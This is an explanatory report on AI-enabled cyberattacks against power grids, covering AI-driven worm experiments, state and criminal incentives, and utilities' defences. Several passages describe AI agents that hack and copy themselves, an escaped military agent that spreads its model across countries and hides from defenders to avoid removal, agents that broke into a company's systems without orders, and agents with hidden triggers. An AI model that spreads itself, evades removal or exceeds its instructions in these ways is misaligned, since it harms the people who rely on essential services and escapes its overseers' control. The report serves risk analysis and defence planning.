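In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which the University of Toronto believes is the first demonstration that a freely available AI model can power a worm of this kind. They released a prototype into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux and Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and ran 15 seven-day trials without directing the worm. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that can run on a single powerful graphics processor.

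On average, the worm took full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take control succeeded, and the most common problem was faulty code. But when one copy failed, others could try the same machine again.

The researchers also included three machines with flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training ended. Using published information about those flaws, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Such a worm could therefore exploit newly announced flaws before many companies patch them.

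The network was about as easy a target as a worm could have. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, so the vulnerable share in the spreading condition was 100%. Every machine could reach all the others, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Because the vulnerable share and the worm's reach were already at their maximum, the experiment mainly tested the chance of success. The researchers said it did not measure how well the worm would find rare targets in a well-protected network.

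Guan and colleagues report that the worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because attacking each machine required hundreds of calls to the AI model. If the number of infected machines had doubled at a steady rate over those five days, each doubling would have taken about 30 hours, and the worm would have needed three weeks to go from one machine to WannaCry's 200,000. But the number rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off, so the experiment did not show the accelerating growth of a pandemic, though a network of 33 machines may be too small to show it.

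In the main trials, the AI model ran on a shared pool of processors outside the simulated network, so the worm did not have to install the model on each powerful machine it captured. The researchers tested that installation step separately, and it worked in about 69% of 32 attempts. They acknowledged that a real worm starting with a single suitable machine might spread more slowly.

In other ways, the experiment understates what an attacker could do. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and better open-weight models have come out since the one they used. An attacker could also start from thousands of machines instead of one. The university said that building such a worm still takes technical expertise, although an attacker needs that expertise only once, before releasing it.

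A separate test suggests this kind of ability is improving quickly. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to break into a vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and its successor Opus 4.6 in 81%. An open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor copied itself in 33% of attempts. At that rate, each copy would have to attack just over three vulnerable machines for the worm to keep growing, while at 81% it would need to attack only one or two.

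Neither study included the controllers that run power equipment. The expert survey in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covered worm attacks that cause at least $10 billion of damage, a threshold that NotPetya reached without cutting anyone's power.

### The case for a catastrophic military worm

Dubber and Lazar made the most detailed argument that self-spreading AI could bring down critical infrastructure. In June 2025 they described "military AI cyber agents", AI systems that would plan and carry out attacks for a government without human direction. They feared that a government would lose control of such a system and be unable to remove it from the internet. Their conclusion depends on four premises: that such agents are feasible, that governments will build them to attack infrastructure, that the agents will be very hard to remove because they keep copying themselves,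 and that infected networks will cause essential services to fail.

Dubber and Lazar argued that AI tools could already do almost every stage of an attack, from studying a target to keeping hidden access, but that reliably choosing actions and coordinating the other tools was the weak point. Critics might object that AI agents are too fragile to work for long without supervision, especially against defenders who try to mislead them. Dubber and Lazar answered that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than a physical battlefield, because data travels in standard formats. They added that WannaCry and NotPetya caused enormous damage without being able to adapt.

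Events since then have strengthened this premise. OpenAI's agents divided the attack on Hugging Face among themselves, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run. But the comparison with the 2017 worms is weaker evidence than Dubber and Lazar suggested. Those worms did not need to adapt because so many office computers ran the same software, whereas the software on power plant equipment is less uniform.

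Dubber and Lazar expected governments to build these agents because threatening an enemy's power, fuel and water supplies is a cheap way to coerce it. A small country might want an automatic system that would retaliate if an enemy destroyed its leadership. They thought an arms race would push governments to deploy the agents before testing them properly, and that a ban would fail because countries cannot inspect one another's secret software.

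The risk of losing control could also discourage a government that depends on the same computers as its enemy from releasing a worm. NotPetya hit Russia's biggest oil company and the country's banks, as Fortune's *Cyber Attack Strikes Airports, Banks, and Oil Giants in Russia and Ukraine* (2017) reported. A worm that adapted to each new target would be even harder to confine to one country. But the risk did not stop Russian military intelligence from releasing NotPetya. Dubber and Lazar also worried that an agent could escape during development, before anyone had decided to use it.

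They thought an escaped agent could cause a catastrophe because it could copy itself onto new machines, whereas a physical weapon runs out of fuel or ammunition. They imagined an agent whose model was divided among computers in many countries, with spare pieces to replace any that defenders removed. They conceded that the agent would be slow, since the pieces would have to exchange large amounts of data over unreliable connections, but expected engineers to solve the problem within a few years.

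The Toronto research partly answers the objection about computing power. Its worm used a model that fits on one processor, so the worm did not have to split the model among distant machines. Such processors are common in data centres and research laboratories but much rarer in ordinary offices. Infected machines without one relied on machines that had one, so cutting the connections between them would leave many copies of the worm unable to plan new attacks.

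Another objection is that defenders would notice such large files moving between computers. Dubber and Lazar pointed to past thefts in which hackers copied hundreds of gigabytes before anybody stopped them. They also suggested that an agent could put its full model on only a few neglected machines and small programs everywhere else. This is a good argument that an agent could hide while it spread, but a weaker one that it could stay hidden while disabling infrastructure, because the damage would alert defenders all over the world. Some might then disconnect machines that the worm had not yet reached, as the Spanish energy companies did in 2017.

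The premise that infected networks would lead to failures of power, water and fuel has the least evidence. Like any attacker, a worm would have to cross from office networks into separate control systems and do harm that staff could not quickly reverse. Dubber and Lazar recommended dividing networks more strictly and keeping manual controls, which implies that these measures could limit the damage. They argued that many operators still lack them because of the cost.

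Differences between power plants may protect them less than they used to. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that industrial systems had relied on being obscure, but AI agents could now supply the specialist knowledge that attackers lacked. His comment appears in CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The report also describes a July 2026 campaign in which attackers using AI agents broke into at least seven energy companies and stole data, but it does not mention any power cuts.

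In the Johns Hopkins simulation, attackers blacked out the north-eastern United States in most campaigns when the plant compromise rate was 20%. If a worm entered the office networks of 60% of power plants, about the share of machines that the Toronto worm infected, it would also have to gain the power to damage generators at a third of those plants to reach that rate. If it managed this at only one in twenty, the rate would be 3% and the attack would almost certainly fail. A worm would make it much easier to reach many plants on the same day, but it would face the same protective equipment at each one.

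### How losing computers could prolong a blackout

Even if a worm could not cut the power, it could slow recovery from a blackout with another cause. When WannaCry struck, many NHS organisations could not email national officials, and it was not immediately clear who should lead the response because nobody had rehearsed for a national cyberattack. Staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones, which in a large blackout would work only until the mobile networks failed. At Maersk, according to Davis, NotPetya also wiped the contacts from phones that synchronised with the company's email.

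Utilities also use ordinary computers to schedule repair crews, find spare parts and order fuel. If a worm disabled those computers, staff would have to work from paper records or memory, and their suppliers might have to do the same. Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya's knock-on losses were concentrated among companies with few alternative suppliers, and utilities have few alternative suppliers for equipment such as large transformers.

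Utilities would also find it harder to get outside help. At the time of WannaCry, more than 80 companies had joined a programme in which utilities lend one another cybersecurity staff, according to T&D World. That programme would not work well if most members needed help at once. Maersk rebuilt its computers in ten days, but it had electricity and outside suppliers. In a blackout, technicians would need power to restore the computers, including some that grid engineers might need to get the grid running again.

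The 2015 attack in Ukraine is a reason not to overstate this danger. Crews restored power by hand within hours, even though the attackers had also erased data on the utilities' computers. But the rest of the national grid was still running. Restarting a whole region would take much more communication between control rooms, power plants and crews, so losing computers would probably cause longer delays.

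A worm and a blackout are unlikely to coincide by chance. If a worm disabled utilities' office computers for ten days once every ten years, a blackout on a random date would have about a 0.3% chance of falling within those ten days. But attackers could choose the timing. They could release a worm just before attacking the grid, or release it after a storm had already cut power to millions of people, in which case they would not need to damage any generators.

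## Who would launch such an attack, and would AI make them more willing?

Attackers who could cause a wide, long-lasting outage may not want to. The leading states are the most capable, but they have strong reasons to hold back in peacetime. Terrorist groups have fewer reasons to hold back but are much less capable, and ransomware gangs would probably lose money from a national blackout. A war between major powers would remove many of the states' reasons for restraint, so most of the risk may come from such a war.

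AI affects these attackers differently because different things stop them. Easier hacking does little to change the decision of a government that expects devastating retaliation, but it could make an attack much more likely from a group that lacks only the skill. AI agents are a separate risk because one might cause an outage that nobody ordered.

### Why leading states hold back

GovAI argues that the leading states may already have the operational capacity for the $100 billion attack it studied, and that fear of retaliation or escalation deters them outside active conflict. If so, a lack of capability is not what stops them, and GovAI considers AI's effect on these states unclear. The Volt Typhoon intrusions fit this argument, because the hackers had years of access and never tried to cut the power. But a government that was not yet sure its attack would work could also have behaved this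 way.

Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, described the same restraint in Axios' *The Big One*. He said hostile governments know the United States would respond to an attack, and perhaps not only in cyberspace. In theory the response could even be nuclear. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2022 the US government refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage". A week-long national blackout might well count as damage on that level.

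An attack also uses up the attacker's hidden access to the target's systems. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would probably hit a few targets or one industry. He thought it would make no sense for an attacker to use its best resources on everything at once.

States accept some risk of being caught. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of secret tampering with AI models, says diplomatic damage and possible retaliation restrain states but still judges them the most likely to attempt such tampering. A government can hope that subtle sabotage goes unnoticed, but it can't hope the same of a blackout affecting tens of millions of people. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the state attackers aim for smaller outages for this reason. AI might therefore make leading states more willing to cause brief, local outages but no more willing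 to cause a national one.

Restraint also varies with a government's situation. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Axios that an attack of unprecedented scale was certain, perhaps in one year or five. He named Russia as a possible culprit because it was "more desperate" than China. The other former officials and experts Axios interviewed were less definite.

### Could AI make cyberattacks more useful to states?

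Bahrami and colleagues offer another explanation for why states have not relied on cyberattacks to win wars. They argue that the attacks have been too slow, too weak and too hard to control, and they call these limits a "digital ceiling". Military commanders need a weapon to work at a set time, with a predictable result, and to be available again the next day. Hackers often can't promise this, because a small change to the target's software can cut off their access without warning.

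The paper draws on researcher Lennart Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma", which holds that hackers who gain speed, intensity or control usually lose some of the other two. For example, hackers who hurry have less time to learn how a system works, so their attack may do little or spread further than they intended. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it also attacked the country's communications and energy networks, but the attacks were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly.

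Bahrami and colleagues think the ceiling comes mostly from a shortage of human labour, which AI could relieve. AI agents could watch every target, adjust when its software changed and find a new way in when defenders closed an old one. A government could then strike many targets when its military plan required it, and strike again later. It could also reveal one method to make a threat believable, knowing that it could find others. Mandia expects attackers to save their best access, but they would have less reason to do so if AI could find more.

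The same paper describes a theoretical scenario in which an attacker causes faults faster than engineers can fix them. The damage would accumulate, and a grid could stay down for weeks even if every fault were reversible. This assumes that the attacker can still reach the equipment during the blackout.

The paper's strongest evidence comes from attacks on Iran that it attributes to Israel. Hackers disabled about 80% of the country's 4,300 petrol stations in October 2021 and about 70% in December 2023, after Iran had two years to improve its defences. In June 2025, attacks on an Iranian bank and a cryptocurrency exchange followed within days of the first Israeli airstrikes. These cases make it plausible that a state can keep access to another country's systems for years and use it when its leaders choose.

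These attacks are weaker evidence about AI. The first came before today's AI agents existed, and Bahrami and colleagues infer much of AI's role from the number of systems that Israel would have had to monitor. They found no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign run with AI, and no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour. The state behind the attacks could have done more, but deliberately left some petrol stations working.

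Fear of retaliation can restrain states in some conflicts and the ineffectiveness of cyberattacks can restrain them in others, so GovAI and Bahrami et al. disagree less than they seem to. Russia was willing to bomb Ukraine's power stations, so fear of retaliation can't explain why its cyberattacks did so little. Fear better explains why China hasn't attacked the American grid.

AI could also weaken one of the two restraints while strengthening the other. Governments would have more reason to use cyberattacks if AI made them more reliable, but an attack as destructive as a bombing would give the victim more reason to respond as if it had been bombed. Hackers have often avoided starting wars because their attacks did limited damage, which would not be true of a week-long blackout.

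### Weaker states

Fear of retaliation can't fully explain Iran's limited results. In its *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reports that Iran remains intent on attacking the United States and its allies, but that its successes have been against weaker opponents, such as Albania, and poorly defended targets. During its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran struggled both to stop Israeli cyberattacks and to respond in kind. Iran was already under attack, so its main obstacle was probably a lack of ability.

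The assessment also describes an attack in March 2026, during the American war with Iran. A group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and taken 50 terabytes of data. The shutdown of the small British generator and the attacks on American water systems followed four months later, and Iranian hackers are suspects in both. If they were responsible, they had begun to reach physical equipment, though the effects were small.

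AI could therefore increase the danger from a state like Iran more than from China or Russia, by supplying skills that such a state lacks. It would still have some reason to hold back, because even a government already at war usually has more to lose. A national blackout in the United States might have led to much heavier American strikes.

Energy companies already attract many hackers. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* cites a 2023 study that found almost 40% of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure targeted the energy sector. But many intruders want only information or money, so these attacks aren't evidence that hackers want to black out a country.

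North Korea has a financial reason not to attack power grids. The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year, which helps pay for its weapons. A blackout that closed banks and exchanges would interrupt that income. In a war on the Korean peninsula, the North Korean government might care much less about losing it. North Korean hackers are also carrying out more ransomware attacks, and one of these could accidentally disrupt a power company.

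### Criminals and terrorists

Ransomware gangs need victims who can pay. A company without power, banking or internet access may not be able to, and a national blackout would make the attack a military matter rather than a police one. The gang behind the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack said afterwards that it wanted money and did not want to cause problems for society. Within about a week of the attack, it announced that it was shutting down. A gang can extort many small businesses without provoking a government the way a blackout would.

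AI doesn't change this motive, but it could make accidents more common. The U.S. Intelligence Community says ransomware groups are moving towards faster attacks on more victims. A gang that uses automated tools to attack thousands of companies may not know which of them run a power plant. The likely result is a local outage or a precautionary shutdown, since a gang has no reason to stop engineers from restoring power and a strong reason to hand over the decryption key once it is paid.

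Terrorists may want the disruption that criminals avoid, and some have no territory or economy for a government to threaten. Their bigger obstacle has been lack of ability, given the planning and expertise that Knake thought a grid attack would require. More recently, CSIS warned that AI might enable terrorist groups and even individuals to carry out large cyberattacks.

There is little sign that terrorists are preparing such an attack. The *Annual Threat Assessment* describes al-Qaeda and Islamic State as significantly weaker than at their peaks, and says the most likely terrorist attack is one by a lone person already living in the United States. Its section on cyber threats names states, ransomware groups, other criminals and activist hackers, but no terrorist group. Terrorist groups could change their plans if AI made a grid attack easy.

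Even then, they might choose a different attack. GovAI expects that an AI system able to help low-skilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. A group that wanted to kill people or spread fear might find those other uses easier and more effective than keeping a grid down for a week. It might also settle for a smaller outage, which would still attract worldwide attention.

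### Lower costs, more attackers and harder attribution

Cheaper attacks matter most to groups that do not fear retaliation. Suppose an attack costs $100 million to prepare, and a government expects retaliation to cost it another $100 billion. If AI cut the preparation cost by 90%, the government's total cost would fall by less than 0.1%. For a group that expected no retaliation, the total would fall by 90%.

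The chance of an attack also depends on the number of capable attackers. Emerson Brooking, a security policy expert, said that AI tools had given more attackers than ever the means to find and exploit weaknesses, potentially against hundreds of targets at once (Skinner, 2026, *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*). If each capable attacker had a 0.1% chance of attempting a national blackout in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 0.5% with five attackers and 39% with 500.

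Most of the newcomers would be less skilled. If the five were leading states whose attempts had a 30% chance of success, together they would have about a 0.15% chance of causing a blackout each year. Five hundred weaker groups whose attempts had a 1% chance of success would have about a 0.5% chance. These numbers are invented, but many weak attackers can be more dangerous than a few excellent ones if only a lack of ability holds them back.

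Attackers have less reason to hold back if they don't expect to be identified, because a government can't retaliate without a target. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) contrasts cyberattacks with nuclear ones. Satellites can detect missile launches and forensic tests can help to trace nuclear material, so no country could expect to get away with a nuclear attack. AI might make it impossible to identify with confidence who carried out other attacks, for example if AI agents imitated another group's methods and working hours.

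Leading states would probably gain the least from this, because investigators also consider motive and timing. If the western United States lost power during a crisis over Taiwan, officials would suspect China whatever evidence the hackers left. Investigators agreed that Russia attacked Poland even though they disagreed about which Russian service was responsible.

A criminal or terrorist group has less to fear from military retaliation than a state does. It still risks arrest, or pressure from the government of the country it operates in, but both depend on someone identifying it. If attacks became harder to trace, those risks could lose most of their deterrent effect. A weaker state could also use such a group to attack on its behalf and deny involvement.

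Misplaced blame is also a danger. Skinner describes a series of American computer outages in November 2026, which affected Microsoft, banks and air traffic. Officials found no evidence that the outages were connected or malicious, but one prominent activist blamed foreign enemies. During a military crisis, a government might feel it had less time to investigate the cause.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

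The threat of retaliation restrains an AI agent only through the people who control it. Nakasone raised the possibility that a government could breach systems essential to food and water supplies, lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. The government might have wanted only to keep its access for a future war.

Hackers have caused accidents like this without AI. In 2017, intruders unintentionally shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant while tampering with its safety controllers. AI agents could also take actions that no human chose, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

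An accidental outage would probably be small. Suppose a state kept an AI agent inside each of 300 utilities, and each agent had a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of accidentally causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage would be about 3% a year, but a single mistake would usually affect only one utility. A wide blackout would require either many agents making the same mistake at once, perhaps because of a faulty update, or one mistake on a grid that was already close to failure. An accidental blackout would also be less likely than a deliberate one to last a week, because nobody would be trying to obstruct repairs.

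Somebody else might also have tampered with the agent. *AI Integrity* gives the example of a military drone that behaves normally in tests but fails to attack when it recognises an enemy's markings. A hacking agent with a similar hidden trigger could cause an outage that the victim considered an attack, even though the agent's operators hadn't intended it.

The greater danger may be how a government responds. The former officials and experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried that AI would both carry out attacks and detect them, and that leaders would rely on its reports to decide whether to retaliate. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* similarly warns that AI-enabled operations could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between.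 An accident too small to black out a country might then lead to a war in which states attack grids on purpose.

### Peacetime and war between major powers

The threat of retaliation deters less once two countries are already attacking each other. Stockton cites the US intelligence community's view that Chinese leaders would attack the American grid and other infrastructure to cause panic and hinder the deployment of US forces. He adds that Chinese researchers are studying how to cause cascading blackouts, especially in the Western Interconnection, which powers the seaports that the United States would use to send forces to East Asia.

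The Volt Typhoon intrusions fit this timing, and the U.S. Intelligence Community reports that both China and Russia are continuing such preparations.

American intelligence agencies judge that Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to the US transport sector if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, according to a passage of their 2026 assessment quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This forecast concerns transport, so it is only indirect evidence about electricity. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment underestimates cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan.

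Some restraint would remain even in a war. China might fear that blacking out American cities would bring strikes on its own cities or, at worst, nuclear escalation. It might also doubt that the attack would work. Stockton wants to increase that doubt through "deterrence by denial", which means convincing an enemy that an attack would fail rather than threatening retaliation. If Bahrami and colleagues are right that AI makes cyberattacks more reliable, AI would weaken deterrence by denial during a war, when the threat of punishment had already lost much of its force.

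A war would also make outages in several countries more likely. In peacetime, attacking more countries would make more enemies, but a state already fighting an alliance would have a military reason to disrupt several members at once, particularly those that hosted bases or supplied weapons.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the chance of war could matter. At the starting point, a major-power war has a 2% chance of beginning each year, and such a war has a 20% chance of including an attack that causes a wide, long-lasting outage. In a year without such a war, the chance of such an outage from an attack is 0.05%.

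| Assumption | Yearly risk from war | Yearly risk in peacetime | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 0.40% | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| AI doubles the peacetime risk | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| AI raises the chance of success in a war to 30% | 0.60% | 0.05% | 0.65% |
| AI raises the yearly chance of war to 3% | 0.60% | 0.05% | 0.65% |
| AI multiplies the peacetime risk by ten | 0.40% | 0.49% | 0.89% |

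In the starting estimate, war accounts for almost nine-tenths of the risk, so doubling the peacetime risk would barely change the total. A tenfold increase in peacetime risk would roughly double the total. An increase that large could happen if AI gave many unrestrained groups abilities that only leading states have now.

People who think war is much less likely, or that grids would hold up better under attack, will give more weight to peacetime attacks. Past cyberattacks can't settle the question, because major powers have not fought a war with each other since hackers first cut off customers' electricity in 2015.

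## Can defenders keep pace with AI-assisted attackers?

AI helps attackers and defenders find the same flaws, so the outcome depends largely on who acts on them first. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but a power company may need months to install the fix, and some of its equipment will never get one. Defenders may well have the advantage in the long run, but old industrial equipment could stay exposed for years after attackers gain cheap access to models as good as today's best.

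### Why industrial systems are different

A model that can find a flaw in a program can help a criminal exploit it or help the program's maker remove it. The maker has some advantages, because it has the source code, can search for flaws before releasing the product, and can protect every customer with one fix. But defenders have to protect every system they run, while an attacker needs only one way in.

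Withers (2025) wrote in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. Security software has long used machine learning to recognise malware that rewrites its own code. By 2018, such malware made up as much as 94% of the malicious programs that defenders discovered. Withers warned that more capable models could end the defenders' advantage.

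If both sides have comparable AI tools, the advantage would shift to work where people still add something, such as niche skills, insider access and operations against physical equipment, according to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Utility engineers know their own plants better than any intruder does, but they can't repair a control system as quickly as a software company can repair a website.

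### How long each step takes

In 2025 the NCSC found that attackers needed only days to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack, and that AI could shorten this to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*. Siemens Energy, which sells equipment to utilities, puts the time at 15 minutes in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026). This figure is probably closer to the fastest case than the average.

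Defenders need longer. Maintainers of open-source software take about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Anthropic reports to them, according to the security company SecurityPal (2026). Customers then have to install the fix. American reliability rules require operators of the more important grid control systems to review new security patches at least once every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install a patch or plan another way to reduce the risk.

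| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From a flaw's disclosure to a working attack | Days in 2025; possibly hours or minutes with AI |
| From a report to a fix, for serious open-source flaws | About two weeks |
| From a patch's release to its installation, under American grid rules | Up to about 70 days, or longer with a plan to limit the risk |
| Service life of an industrial controller | Typically 10–15 years |

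The 70 days are a legal limit, so they don't show how long utilities usually take. Some utilities are faster, and local networks that the rules don't cover may be slower. The figure for controllers comes from guidance by NIST, the American standards institute. The same guidance gives three to five years for ordinary office computers.

Faster attacks matter most to organisations that patch quickly. Suppose a bank installs patches after four days and attackers need three days to exploit a flaw. The bank is exposed for one day, but if AI cuts the attackers' time to a few hours, it is exposed for nearly four. A utility that takes 70 days to patch was exposed for 67, so the same change increases its exposure by less than 5%.

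The number of flaws may matter more to the utility. If researchers disclose one serious flaw a year in its control system, at random times, and each stays unpatched for 70 days, the utility has at least one unpatched flaw about 17% of the time. With five flaws a year, that rises to 62%. If the utility could install every patch within a day, it would be about 1% even with five flaws a year. The number of patches is likely to grow, because AI is uncovering old programming mistakes. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to expect fixes for decades of neglected problems.

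### Why utilities can't just install the patch

Installing a patch often means restarting the controller, and operators can't safely restart a controller while it is running a turbine. They usually wait for planned maintenance, which may come only once or twice a year. Before they install the patch, the supplier has to confirm that it will work with the rest of the plant's equipment. If the controller is old, the supplier may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business.

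A bad patch can also disable systems, just as an attack can. American utilities escaped the worst of CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 partly because they tested updates before installing them. A rule that forced them to install every patch within hours would remove that protection.

Scanning for flaws can make an old controller freeze, even if the same scan would not affect an office computer. Engineers therefore prefer to test on spare equipment, but few utilities own a copy of everything they operate. AI can reduce the work by reading a controller's code and settings without touching the live machine. Someone still has to check that the repaired controller runs the machine properly.

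Regulators decide which costs many American utilities can recover from their customers, which may also limit what the utilities spend on technology (Mak, 2026, *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*).

### The case for defenders

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI can transform American cyber defence if the government and companies deploy the tools quickly and widely. AI could search for flaws, watch networks for intruders and begin repairs faster than people can. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes a similar combination of stronger systems, better detection and automated response.

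Finding flaws before release could have the most lasting effect. Suppose the software for a new controller contains 100 flaws and its maker uses an AI model to find and fix 90 of them. Most of the flaws that attackers could find with the same model would already be fixed. Attackers with a better model might find five of the remaining ten, but they would have found far more if the maker had not checked. The government already sees some of this benefit. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Chichester, an NCSC official, said AI was finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

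The US Energy Department is using AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Such a model could help a utility decide which of its many flaws to fix first, because most would not help an attacker cause a large blackout.

Automated monitoring may work especially well on industrial networks, where the same controllers exchange much the same messages every day. An unusual command should stand out more there than on an office network, where traffic changes constantly as people visit websites and install programs. Monitoring only helps, however, if the utility collects the data and somebody responds to the alarm.

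These benefits are mostly still to come. CSIS found that the strongest results from AI-based defence came from controlled tests or pilot projects. The tools can also create new problems. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of the code it writes. Attackers have fed misleading text or data to defensive AI systems to make them reveal information or act against their owners.

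### A dangerous transition

Withers gave three reasons why the balance could move towards attackers. One is that the most capable models are expensive to run, and a defender would need to apply them to every system, while an attacker could choose a few promising targets.

Late-2026 prices make this less worrying than it was. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardest test network had a median cost of $168. At that price, running one simulated attack a week on each of America's 3,300 electric utilities would cost about $29 million a year, or less than $9,000 per utility. Real networks are larger than the test network, so the cost could be many times higher. Even then, a utility would probably spend more on people to check the findings and repair the equipment than on the simulated attacks.

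Withers also worried about attacks that run from start to finish without people. They would be easier to coordinate with a military operation and would leave people less time to stop a conflict from escalating. Such attacks were only a prediction when the study appeared in September 2025, but ten months later AI agents broke into Hugging Face without human orders.

His remaining concern was reliability, which I would expect to matter most on a power grid.

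An attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can tolerate a tool that sometimes fails, but a utility can't. Suppose an automatic defence protects 300 power plants and wrongly disconnects each plant once every 1,000 days. That would cause about 110 false disconnections a year, which could do more harm than the attacks. Utilities therefore have good reason to keep a person in charge of these decisions, even though this slows their response.

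CSIS also expects organisations to be severely vulnerable until they have fully installed AI-based defences, and warns that attackers could move too fast for defenders' existing procedures in the meantime. This period could be very long for industrial equipment, which is replaced slowly. If utilities replaced controllers that last 15 years at a steady rate, and every new one from 2027 onwards were perfectly secure, two-thirds of the old ones would still be in service in 2032 and the last would be replaced in 2042.

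Attackers will probably have capable models long before then. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in response to AISI's test results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. The NCSC also thinks any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is likely to be out of date.

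The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards. It did not conclude that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, although detection helps only if they respond in time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the test's computers had only the patches available before September 2026 and that one Windows security feature was switched off, which leaves some doubt about whether the models could compromise better-maintained networks.

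### Has restricting the best models bought time?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. This scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix important software before attackers had a similar model. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The scheme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

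Repairs lagged far behind discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, or 6%, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. Part of the gap arose because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But SecurityPal reports that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic concluded that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the main limit on progress.

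Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in 113 software projects. Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn or duplicate reports than fixed flaws, so VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were genuine. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one of five reported vulnerabilities was real. Programmers have examined curl unusually closely, so it may not be typical, but false reports take up maintainers' time in any project.

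In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. If other models are as good, restricting Mythos gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic intended. CSIS reports that, according to most assessments, China will have similar models within about a year, if it doesn't already.

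Even if defenders do get a head start, it may be too short for utilities. If a software maker needs two weeks to write a fix and a utility takes 70 days to install it, the total is 12 weeks, which fits within a four-month lead. But when researchers found a remote shutdown flaw in solar microinverters, the manufacturer expected its fix to take three months. With 70 days for installation, the total would be about 160 days, which is longer than a four-month lead and only three weeks shorter than a six-month one.

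The US government has also sought more time. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a 30-day review of new frontier models before release, and CSIS supports the review. Thirty days may be enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but grid operators have more than twice that long to install a patch.

### The August warning and help for utilities

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations warned that there were only months left to prepare for widespread AI-enabled attacks. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which contains their open letter, asks organisations to treat security as urgently as a serious incident, governments to pay for defence at essential services that can't afford it, and AI companies to provide models, money and practical help. Where a patch would disrupt an essential service,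 it recommends using other protections and checking that those protections work.

Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that the letter's signatories did not commit to any deadlines or investments. Many of them also sell the products the letter recommends.

A week later, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion, mainly in subsidised access to its security models, for defenders with limited resources. Grid and water operators are among those given priority. OpenAI checks users before giving them access and reserves its more specialised models for approved organisations. It also offers training, since a small utility may have nobody who can judge whether a reported flaw is real.

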